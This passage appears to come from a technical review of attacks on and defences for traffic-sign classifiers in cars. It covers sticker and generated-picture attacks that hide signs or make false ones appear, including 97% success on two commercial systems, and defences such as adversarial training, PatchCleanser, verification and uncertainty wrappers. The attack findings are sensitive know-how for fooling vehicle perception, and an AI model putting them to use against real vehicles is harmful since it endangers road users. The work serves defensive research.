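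$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

If there are ten chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, hiding works in

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

of approaches. Appearing works in all but one in ten billion. Even a fake sign that fools the car with a probability of only 0.1 each time appears in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches. A defence faces the reverse problem: it needs to restore only one correct detection to defeat a hiding attack, but has to prevent every false one to defeat an appearing attack.

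The number of chances depends on the distance *d* over which the car can detect the sign, its speed *v* and the time *t* it needs to store a detection:

$$m = \frac{d}{v\,t}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a detection distance of 30 m and a storage time of one second, the car has about two chances to detect the sign, and an attack with *f* = 0.9 hides it in 80% of approaches. At 8 km/h, the speed used in the car tests, the car has about 13 chances, and the same attack hides the sign in 24% of approaches. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the actual storage time. Seeing the sign for one second was enough for the three cars with memory, but a shorter view might also have been enough.

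Wang's team call their versions of these measures SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing. They usually know an attack's success rate only for *n* stretches of road, such as 0–5 m and 5–10 m from the sign, so they raise each stretch's rate to the power *m*/*n* and multiply the results together. They then average this product over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

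They applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors and public detectors instead of cars. The table shows both the usual average over distances and SysHA, for the model on which the team computed each attack and for six other models.

| Attack | Computed-on model, average | Computed-on model, SysHA | Six other models, average | Six other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
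| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak over one part of the car's approach. FTE succeeded in 88.9% of frames within 5 m of the sign but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 m, where the car would almost certainly detect the sign and keep it in memory. The appearing version of SIB had a lower frame-by-frame success rate than the hiding version, but its SysAA was 87.6% on the model the attack was computed for and 64.2% on the other models.

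### When the frames aren't independent

The formulas multiply probabilities as if the frames were independent. But successive frames show the same sign in much the same light, so an attack that succeeds in one frame is more likely to succeed in the next. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than the formulas predict, and making one appear is harder.

Suppose that the hiding attack above succeeds with probability 0.99 at each chance on dull days and 0.81 on bright days, and that half the days are dull. Its average is still 0.9, but it now hides the sign in

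$$\frac{0.99^{10} + 0.81^{10}}{2} \approx 51\%$$

of approaches. In the extreme case, all ten chances succeed or fail together, and the figure is 90%. The table also gives the corresponding results for a fake sign with an average success rate of 0.1.

| Relation between the ten chances | Hiding, average 0.9 | Appearing, average 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Depends on the day | 51% | 49% |
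| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

When the success rate per chance is equal, an appearing attack is still at least as easy as a hiding attack, but the gap can shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues calculate a gap of up to 93.8 percentage points for five chances at 50% each. If the chances were completely correlated, both attacks would succeed in 50% of approaches.

Their own results contain a sign of this effect. RP2 has a lower average success rate on the six other models than on the one it was computed for, yet its SysHA is more than twice as high. This is probably because it fooled a few of the six models at nearly every distance and the rest much less often. Averaging over models hides this, just as averaging over days does. The car tests look similar, since each pattern worked in either all three runs or none.

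### Fog and faulty cameras

The same reasoning applies when nobody has designed the error. Fog gets less harmful as the car approaches. Suppose a system misses a foggy sign with probabilities of 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 at four successive distances (values chosen only for illustration). On average it misses the sign 56% of the time, but the chance of missing it at all four distances is

$$0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 \approx 3\%.$$

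Again this assumes independence, and a sign whose digits have faded may be hard to read at every distance.

Memory helps little against a camera fault that spoils the whole picture, such as bad focus, because the camera may never capture a clear view of the sign. It helps much more against a dead column on the sensor, because one clear view before or after the sign crosses the column is enough.

Memory can also preserve false detections. At 25 frames a second, a camera takes 90,000 pictures an hour. If noise caused a false sign in one frame out of 100,000 and the car stored every detection immediately, the driver would see a false sign about once an hour on average. Requiring several consecutive detections would remove most of these errors, but it would also leave fewer chances to store a real sign. This rule wouldn't help against a scratch that causes the same false detection in frame after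 frame.

GTSRB measures misreadings, which are a different problem from hiding and appearing. In a misreading, the car finds the sign but stores the wrong number, and what the driver sees depends on whether a later reading replaces it. For example, a car approaching a 30 sign in fog might read 80, 80, 30 and 30. The driver sees 80 if the car keeps the first reading, or 30 if the last reading replaces it.

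Replacing old readings with new ones is the better rule in fog, but it could be the worse rule if the lens is cracked near its edge, because the sign moves outwards in the image and reaches the crack at the end of the approach. Wang and colleagues describe both rules but did not test which one the cars use. Without that information, even a complete list of a classifier's outputs during an approach isn't enough to predict what the display will show.

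### Natural-looking pictures on two commercial systems

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should succeed more often on production cars than hiding attacks did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. Some of them had also worked on the NDSS study.

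DiffSign steers a text-to-image model towards pictures that a detector mistakes for a particular sign, while penalising features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". The results resemble street art or advertising. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

The team tried to make one car report a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. After every run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, which probably means it failed once in 30 or 40 runs.

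This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks and fits the prediction about memory. But DiffSign is also a newer method, and the signs and test conditions differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase is due to memory. Repeated drives past the same picture on the same afternoon are also weak evidence for what would happen with other cars or in other weather.

DiffSign's pictures, too, are only relatively "natural-looking". In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign of the type it imitated, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. But only 41% thought that the picture was likely to appear in everyday life, although this was well above the 12% for SIB.

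In the researchers' driving simulation, a self-driving car stopped for a DiffSign picture imitating a stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the appearing attacks that predate DiffSign, including SIB. Ma and colleagues explain that the car detected the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect its decision. In a separate outdoor test, a detector recognised the SIB pattern from about 15 m and the DiffSign picture from 30 m.

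A high SysAA doesn't guarantee that a car will brake. SIB scored 64% to 87.6% on SysAA because the measure counts a late detection as a success. Detecting a stop sign late may have no effect, but detecting a speed limit late still can, because the new limit applies only after the car has passed the sign. The tests on the two production cars showed that a false 5 km/h limit can reach the display, but the researchers did not report whether either car slowed down.

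## Training and certified defences

Every defence for a sign classifier relies on assumptions about the disturbance. Training on images with artificial fog works if that fog resembles real fog, and a proof that no sticker can change the classifier's answer covers only stickers up to a certain size. When those assumptions are wrong, a defence may do nothing or even make the classifier worse.

### Training on altered pictures

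The simplest defence is data augmentation, in which the engineer alters training images but keeps their labels, so that the network learns from conditions the camera never recorded. This assumes the engineer knows what will go wrong and can imitate it. In the Florence experiments on camera faults, training on icy images improved a network's recognition of icy images far more than training on images with any other single fault did.

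Augmentation also picks its changes at random, so the network mostly sees typical ones. Suppose that one shadow position in a thousand makes the network misread a certain sign. If training adds a new random shadow to the image in each of 40 rounds, the chance that it ever includes a harmful one is

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 4\%.$$

That may be acceptable for the shadows of trees, but an attacker will search for the harmful position.

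### Training on the worst change

Adversarial training makes that search part of the training. If *w* stands for the network's weights and *ℓ* for the training error, the aim is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The inner part searches for the change *δ* that increases the error on image *x* the most, within the limit *ε*. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. The adjusted network has different weaknesses, so the search starts again with the next batch of images.

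In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) used a typical version of adversarial training, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per batch. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training takes about 21 times as much computation as usual.

The weighted-sum example from the section on robustness shows how this changes a network. There, "50" had a lead of 3 that came from 3,072 colour values with weights of 0.04, and changing each value by 0.03 was enough to reverse the answer. Another network might get the same lead from only 300 values, at places where the digits differ strongly, with weights of 0.1. The same attack would reduce its lead by only

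$$300 \times 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.9.$$

Adversarial training makes a network more likely to learn this second solution. The network stops using many weak clues that help on clean images, which is one reason adversarial training often lowers accuracy on those images.

The result of adversarial training depends on the limit set on pixel changes. Training with a limit of 8/255 does not cover fog or stickers, which change some pixels far more. Even within the limit, it does not guarantee correct classification, because projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss the most harmful change.

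### Learned models of natural variation

The inner search can be over changes to the whole picture instead of separate pixels. Robey and his co-authors replace *x* + *δ* with *G*(*x*, *δ*), where *G*, which they call a model of natural variation, is a program that redraws the picture under other conditions. *δ* is now a short list of numbers that controls, for example, how heavily it snows. *G* is a simple formula for rotation, but no formula is adequate for snow, so they learn *G* from two collections of photographs, one with snow and one without.

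The researchers used MUNIT, software that learns from two collections of pictures to separate what a picture shows from the conditions in which it appears. It then redraws the content under conditions typical of the other collection. The collections needn't show the same signs or have labels, but someone must already have photographed the disturbance, though not necessarily on every type of sign.

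The researchers tried three ways of training with *G*. The first adds three random redrawings of each image, the second makes ten random attempts and keeps the worst, and the third follows gradients to find a difficult *δ*. As published, the second method chooses the worst attempt for a whole batch of 64 images at once. Easy and hard redrawings largely cancel out within a batch, so the batch it selects is typically only about 0.2 standard deviations harder than a random one. Choosing separately for each image would raise this to about 1.5. This may be why the first two methods performed so similarly.

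*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports a test of changed brightness on the ten largest classes of GTSRB. The baseline networks classified about 50% of the images correctly, and training with a learned model raised this by 10 to 20 percentage points. The thesis describes the dark images as night images, but the benchmark's organisers recorded only in daytime. The dark images show signs in shade, against a bright sky or in underexposed pictures, so the experiment provides little evidence about recognising signs lit by headlamps.

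In a similar test in the 2020 paper, networks trained on dark GTSRB images had to classify bright ones. The paper also covers contrast and the artificial weather of CURE-TSR. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Change between training and test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | *G*, random | *G*, worst of ten | *G*, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
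| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, none to snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| CURE-TSR, none to haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, none to rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

The gains are large, but they start from a low level. The classifier had only two convolutional layers, and even the best result on bright GTSRB images leaves more than a third of them misread. The learned model had also seen unlabelled pictures of the test conditions, which ordinary and adversarial training had not. That can't explain the whole gain, because an older method that used the same pictures got only 27.6% on bright GTSRB images. More importantly, the GTSRB comparison doesn't include ordinary brightness augmentation, which multiplies the pixel values by a random factor. This takes almost no compute and might have achieved much of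 the same gain.

More practically, a learned model can be reused. A brightness model learned on GTSRB raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images from 47.6% to 73.0%, so a manufacturer might learn a model of a condition from one country's signs and apply it to another's. Models learned from mild weather also helped in severe weather. In the heaviest rain, the network trained with *G* scored 74.8%, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary network trained on labelled pictures of milder rain. But film-effects software produced all the rain in CURE-TSR, so *G* learned to imitate the software's rain.

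### Learning from descriptions of signs

LAMDA, the method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trains the network with extra information about the signs, without adversarial examples or assumptions about the disturbance. One AI model describes the appearance of each training sign in a sentence, for example as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model, OpenCLIP, converts these sentences into lists of numbers in which similar meanings have similar values. LAMDA averages these lists for each class and does the same with class names such as "speed limit 50".

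During training, a small additional network translates the classifier's image features into the same kind of list. The training error then has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{description}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification error. The second is low when the image features are closer to the description of the correct sign than to any other. The third encourages the classifier to give higher scores to signs whose names are similar to the correct sign's name. After training, the engineer discards the additional network and the descriptions, so LAMDA adds no computation in the car. All the extra work is in training, where someone has to generate the descriptions and set the weights *λ* and *μ*.

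The researchers tested four networks on GTSRB and the American dataset LISA, using computed shadows and light patterns, and stickers made with Eykholt's RP2 method. The table shows accuracy on GTSRB in per cent, before and after adding LAMDA.

| Network | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 99.99 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 99.99 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
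| Swin-T | 99.5 → 99.99 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 99.99 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 58.9 → 60.8 |

On LISA, LAMDA also improved every result under attack, by 1.5 to 13.2 points, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly for one network. In the physical test described earlier, with two printed bars on a single 35 mph sign, correct answers rose from 6 to 12 out of 16.

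The clean accuracy of 99.99% on GTSRB, about one error in 10,000 images, is higher than the best score on the official leaderboard, 99.71%. The published percentages for three of the networks fit a test set of 10,326 images instead of the official 12,630. If the researchers made their own split and didn't keep the images of each physical sign together, the networks could have memorised signs from the test set. But this wouldn't fully explain the high accuracy, because the ordinary networks should then also have scored well above 96%.

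For the two ResNets, the gains under light and stickers are about as large as those on clean images, so some of the improvement may come from better sign recognition in general. The gains under shadow are much larger and are better evidence of robustness. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy under shadow fell 6.4 points below that of ordinary training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters.

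The main tests used only transfer attacks, which the researchers computed on one fixed network per dataset. They showed the same altered images to every network, with and without LAMDA. An attacker who adapted to the defence could do more. The network in the car is an ordinary one after training, so someone with its weights could use them to design stickers against it. Someone who could only query it could keep moving a shadow until the network misread the sign. The attacker might also do best by choosing a wrong answer with a similar description. The descriptions of the 30 and 80 signs differ in little more than the number, so descriptions probably do least to separate the signs that are already easiest to confuse. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work and did not compare LAMDA with adversarial training.

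### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) offers a guarantee against stickers that holds even if the attacker knows the defence. It assumes that the attacker can put any pattern anywhere on the image, but only within one square whose maximum size the defender knows. Since the defender doesn't know where the sticker is, the program tries masks all over the image to cover it.

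The masks have to be large enough that at least one of them covers the whole sticker, wherever it is. If the sticker is *p* pixels wide and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels with a sticker of 5 by 5, a grid of 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels is enough. With only nine masks, each would have to measure 14 by 14, so saving computation means hiding more of the sign.

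Suppose someone puts a sticker on a 50 sign that makes the network read it as 80. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Here they disagree. Most masks leave the sticker visible and give "80", but a mask that covers the sticker gives "50".
3. The program takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. Under the mask that covers the sticker, the answer stays "50" whatever else the second mask hides, so the program returns "50".
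4. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

The attacker could try to create a false minority answer, such as "60", under a mask that leaves the sticker visible. But one of the second masks will cover the sticker and restore the answer "50". Because the answers then disagree, the program rejects "60".

This argument works only if the network can read the sign with parts of it hidden. To certify a test image, the tester takes the unaltered picture *x* with its known label *y* and checks every pair of masks:

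$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j,$$

where ⊙ means applying a mask. If every answer is right, no sticker of the permitted size can change the final answer. A unanimous wrong answer is impossible because one mask always removes the sticker. A wrong minority answer always fails in the second round. If the right answer is in the minority, it always passes under a mask that covers the whole sticker. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself.

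Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass the certification check. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. It doesn't certify any particular sign on the road, because the check needs an unaltered picture and the correct label. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art among certified patch defences for images with a single label.

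### Why masks are costly on traffic signs

With normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified few GTSRB test images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it certified 1.7% of them with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50, against one square sticker covering at most 2.4% of the image.

Many signs differ only in the middle. A dog in a photograph is still recognisable when a square hides its ear, but a speed-limit sign without its digits could show any limit. Masks at the border caused the small network to misread about 3% of the images, while the four masks over the centre caused it to misread 50% to 59%. An image is certified only if the network reads it correctly under all 666 mask combinations, so none of the 651 speed-limit images passed.

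Saxena's team then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. This forces a network to use whatever remains visible, such as the edge of a digit. The defence itself didn't change, so its guarantee still holds. The table gives results in per cent.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | With sticker, no defence | With sticker, defended |
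|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, with masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

The rise in certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% is impressive but somewhat overstates the progress, because PatchCleanser as originally published already trains its classifier on images with random squares blanked out, and the comparison omits that step. The researchers trained each network only once, on the smaller GTSRB training set, and tested 2,000 of the 12,630 test images. The paper doesn't report certified accuracy for speed-limit signs after the new training. These signs make up about a third of the images tested, so the total could be 60% even if certified accuracy on them were zero.

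The defence has a high price on clean signs. ResNet-50 misread 0.8% of them with ordinary training and no defence, and 6.3% with mask training and PatchCleanser. Accuracy falls by 5.5 points on clean signs and rises by 9.1 points on signs with a sticker. If *q* is the share of signs with such a sticker, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

$$9.1\,q > 5.5\,(1-q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 38\%.$$

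No road has that many attacked signs, so the defence makes sense only where a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary error. The stickers in this test were also designed to fool the undefended network, so a sticker designed to fool the defence could lower accuracy below 85.7%, though not below 60.0% on these images.

The guarantee also covers only a small area of a real sign. With the usual margin around the sign, a five-pixel square in a 32-pixel image is about 11 cm wide on a 60 cm sign. McAfee's strip of tape, about 5 cm long, would fit in that square. Eykholt's stop-sign stickers would not fit, because they are spread over several parts of the sign, and neither would a shadow across half the sign. Xiang and colleagues show that the method can be extended to several patches, but this requires hiding even more of the sign.

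Computing time is another obstacle. A clean image that gets the same prediction under every mask needs 36 passes through the network instead of one, and an image whose predictions differ may need up to 666.

### Formal verification

PatchCleanser gets its proof by running the network many times. Formal verification tries to prove from the network's calculations that the answer is right for every image within a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verification programs usually look for a counterexample, and prove the property if they can show that none exists.

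One method tracks ranges instead of single numbers. The edge filter from the first section gave 540 on its example patch. If each pixel may change by up to eight brightness steps, the six non-zero weights can change the result by at most 48, so it must lie between 492 and 588. The program passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible final score for "50" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, this proves that no pixel changes within the limit can make the network choose a different sign.

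The ranges are often wider than necessary because the program does not track that two numbers came from the same pixel. If two numbers are always equal and each lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the program calculates a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up over the layers until the program can no longer prove statements that are true.

An exact method avoids this by considering separate cases. Many networks replace every negative number between layers with zero, an operation called ReLU. Wherever a range includes both negative and positive values, the program has to consider both possibilities. With 20 such places there are about a million cases, and with 300 there are about 10⁹⁰. A first layer of 32 filters on a 32 by 32 image could have up to 28,800 such places. Good verification programs rule out most cases without checking them one by one, but the number of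 cases still grows quickly with the size of the network and of the permitted change.

Small sign classifiers are therefore a natural test problem. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the report on a contest between verification programs, cites GTSRB along with Belgian and Chinese sign collections. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues removed parts of networks to make them easier for such programs to verify, while trying to preserve their accuracy. Scale remains a problem, at least for general tools that check the software running a network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that these tools did best on single layers and functions, and solved fewer than 10% of the problems involving whole networks.

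Besides size, proofs are limited by the kinds of image change they cover. Most concern small pixel changes, so a verified GTSRB classifier could still fail in fog. Robey's thesis also includes work on proofs for learned models of natural variation, with tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Such a proof would be closer to what a car needs, but it would cover only the fog that the model can generate.

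### Effects on other disturbances

A defence against one disturbance can weaken a classifier against another. Take the two weighted-sum networks again, and put a sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on the digits. It covers 75 colour values, and suppose it changes each by 0.5. The lead of 3 shrinks by

$$75 \times 0.04 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 75 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 3.75.$$

The first network, which failed under tiny changes to the whole image, still gives the right answer with the sticker. The second, which resembles an adversarially trained network, withstood the tiny changes, but the sticker makes it give the wrong answer because it relies on fewer parts of the image. Real networks are more complicated, but the two models in the German study of 2021 showed a similar reversal. The pre-trained model was far better than the other when a few pixels could change freely, but far worse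 when all pixels could change slightly.

The LAMDA researchers' tests of older defences show the same kind of conflict. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on GTSRB compared with the same network without the defence.

| Defence | Network | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ResNet-18 | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Fewer brightness levels | ViT-B/16 | +0.5 | −4.7 | −2.9 | +9.0 |
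| Smoothing with a median filter | ViT-B/16 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −5.8 | +7.4 |
| Training with blur and noise | ViT-B/16 | −6.5 | −14.5 | −23.3 | −2.9 |

On these networks, the first three defences worked better against stickers than LAMDA did. An engineer who tested only stickers would therefore have chosen one of the three, and it would have made shadows more dangerous. These defences remove fine detail, which probably damages the computed pattern. But a sign in shadow has little contrast left, and the same processing may remove what the network needs to read it.

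Mask training might also help a network cope with snow, dirt or a water drop that hides part of a sign, because the network learns to read signs with two squares missing. Saxena and colleagues did not test this, and there is no reason to expect the same benefit for noise or overexposure, which affect the whole sign.

The evidence on whether adversarial training helps in bad weather is mixed. It did worse than ordinary training in the brightness and contrast tests on GTSRB. In haze, Robey and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in one experiment and raised it by 28.6 points in another, where the training set also contained mildly hazy images. But the ordinary network in the second experiment scored only 55.2%, slightly less than a similar network that had never seen haze. Its training may have gone badly, in which case much of the gain has nothing to do with adversarial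 training.

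## Recognising when a reading cannot be trusted

None of the defences in the previous section makes a classifier right every time, so a car also needs a way to detect doubtful readings. It can't check during the drive whether a sign read as "50" really says 50, but it can use an estimate of how often such readings are wrong, if that estimate is reliable under the current conditions. It can also check whether the picture is of a kind the classifier was built for. A German classifier might read the number on an American 50 mph sign correctly and with well-founded confidence, but the limit would be about 80 km/h, not 50 km/h.

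### Calibration in clear weather and in fog

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. This match holds only for images like those used to check it, as the table shows with an invented example of 1,000 clean images and 1,000 foggy ones.

| Stated confidence | Clean images | Of these, right | Foggy images | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 (99%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |
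| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If group *b* contains *n* of the *N* images, with accuracy *a* and confidence *c*, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|.$$

In fog, the classifier's average confidence falls from about 95% to 90%, but its accuracy falls to 75%. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is 14.5 percentage points for the foggy images and zero for the clean ones.

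A few foggy images in the test set wouldn't reveal the problem. If they made up 2% of the set, answers given with 99% confidence would be right 98.9% of the time, and answers given with 80% confidence would be right 79% of the time.

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax. Dividing the scores of 5, 2 and 1 from the first section by two lowers the confidence from 94% to 74%. But a constant that suits clean images is too small for foggy ones. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) therefore calibrates the finished model using its outputs on corrupted images. This should help in real fog to the extent that the corrupted images resemble it.

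More elaborate ways of estimating confidence can fail too. *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compared several on medical scans. All were well calibrated on ordinary scans, and all but one were poorly calibrated on corrupted ones. The exception was less accurate than the others on ordinary scans.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

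Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, which also produced the simulated weather described earlier, estimate uncertainty with a component outside the network. This "uncertainty wrapper" uses the current conditions to estimate how likely the classifier's answer is to be wrong.

To build one, an engineer first chooses quality factors, such as rain or darkness. A program then grows a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "is it raining harder than 3 mm an hour?". The program picks the questions that best separate correct sign readings from wrong ones, so each final group contains situations with similar error rates.

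Next, the engineer runs a separate set of labelled images through the classifier and counts the errors in each group. A low count may be luck, so the wrapper reports an upper limit on the error rate. If a group has 200 images and no errors, the limit at 99.9% confidence is

$$1 - 0.001^{1/200} \approx 3.4\%,$$

by the same formula as for the rare classes in GTSRB. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate with such a limit "dependable". An expert can also read the tree and judge whether its questions make sense. The hard boundaries in the title are a drawback of trees: slightly more rain can move a sign into another group and make the estimate jump.

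Finally, the wrapper checks whether the car is within the classifier's intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* illustrates the result with a sign that the network reads as a speed limit of 50, where the wrapper's upper limits hold at a confidence level of 99.99%.

| Position | Rain | Wrapper's upper limit on the chance of error |
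|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 100% |
| Mannheim | None | 0.2% |
| Mannheim | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

### Ten readings of one sign

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to series of images. They used 522 tracks from the GTSRB training set to train the classifier, 392 to calibrate the wrapper and 392 to test it. They added nine kinds of simulated deficit and showed each calibration and test track under 28 realistic combinations of weather and place. They took ten successive images from each of these tracks.

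The classifier misread 7.89% of the single images. A majority vote over the readings so far, with the newest reading breaking ties, lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average over the ten steps and to 3.69% at the tenth. The 5.57% average is the fairer measure of what voting adds, because the sign is also larger by the tenth image.

The wrapper then has to estimate the chance that the vote is wrong. Suppose three readings have uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 2%. Multiplying them gives 0.01%, but this is valid only if the errors are independent, and fog or dirt can spoil all three readings. Taking the smallest value gives 2%, and taking the largest gives 10%. The new wrapper instead gives its decision tree four more factors:

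- the share of readings that agree with the vote
- the number of readings so far
- the number of different answers among them
- the combined certainty of the readings that agree with the vote

The researchers compared the methods by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of error and the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one).

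| Estimate for the voted answer | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper using only the current image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Smallest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.0588 | Almost 0 |
| Wrapper with the four extra factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

A baseline that always gives the average error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0557 × 0.9443, or about 0.0526, which is better than taking the largest uncertainty. The wrapper that used only the current image improved on this baseline by just 5%, and the one with the extra factors by 32%. Most of the gain came from one factor, the share of readings that agree, which lowered the score to 0.0370 on its own. In this test, agreement between readings therefore predicted errors much better than the weather did.

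The new wrapper gave an upper limit of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence for 65.9% of cases. The lowest limit from the older wrapper, without voting, was more than twice as high and covered little more than half as many cases.

The 99.9% confidence level is probably too optimistic, because the calculation appears to treat all the calibration images as independent, although they show only 392 physical signs. Counting signs instead of images would give a limit of 1.7%, even for a group with no errors on any of the 392. That is too pessimistic, since the simulated weather varies, but the true limit may well be above 0.72%. The study also left out the scope check and used only images within the intended scope.

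### Pictures from outside the scope

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, light and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation within such a domain. GPS and a rain sensor can be used to check some of the domain's boundaries, but the software has to examine the camera image to detect an unfamiliar type of sign.

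The video system built by Mishra and colleagues labelled a large blue direction board, unlike any in its training data, as "unknown" with 91% confidence. This is encouraging, but it is one example.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) ran a larger test on GTSRB in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*. They trained separate networks to recognise a sign's type, colour and shape, then checked the answers against rules, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon. They treated a picture as more suspicious if the answers broke a rule. They combined these rules with existing detectors, including an ensemble, which averages several networks. The table gives the share of pairs in which the detector rated an outside picture as more suspicious than a GTSRB sign, and the false alarms on signs when it caught 95% of outside pictures.

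| Detector | Pairs ranked correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence of one network | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Low confidence of an ensemble | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Ensemble and rules | 99.89% | 0.54% |

These results look almost perfect, but the outside pictures were mostly rooms, landscapes, plants, animals and random noise. A car's classifier receives pictures that a detector has already marked as signs, so it has to reject advertisements and foreign signs, which are much harder to tell from the signs it was trained to recognise. The rules also can't detect a 30 misread as an 80, because both signs are round with a red border.

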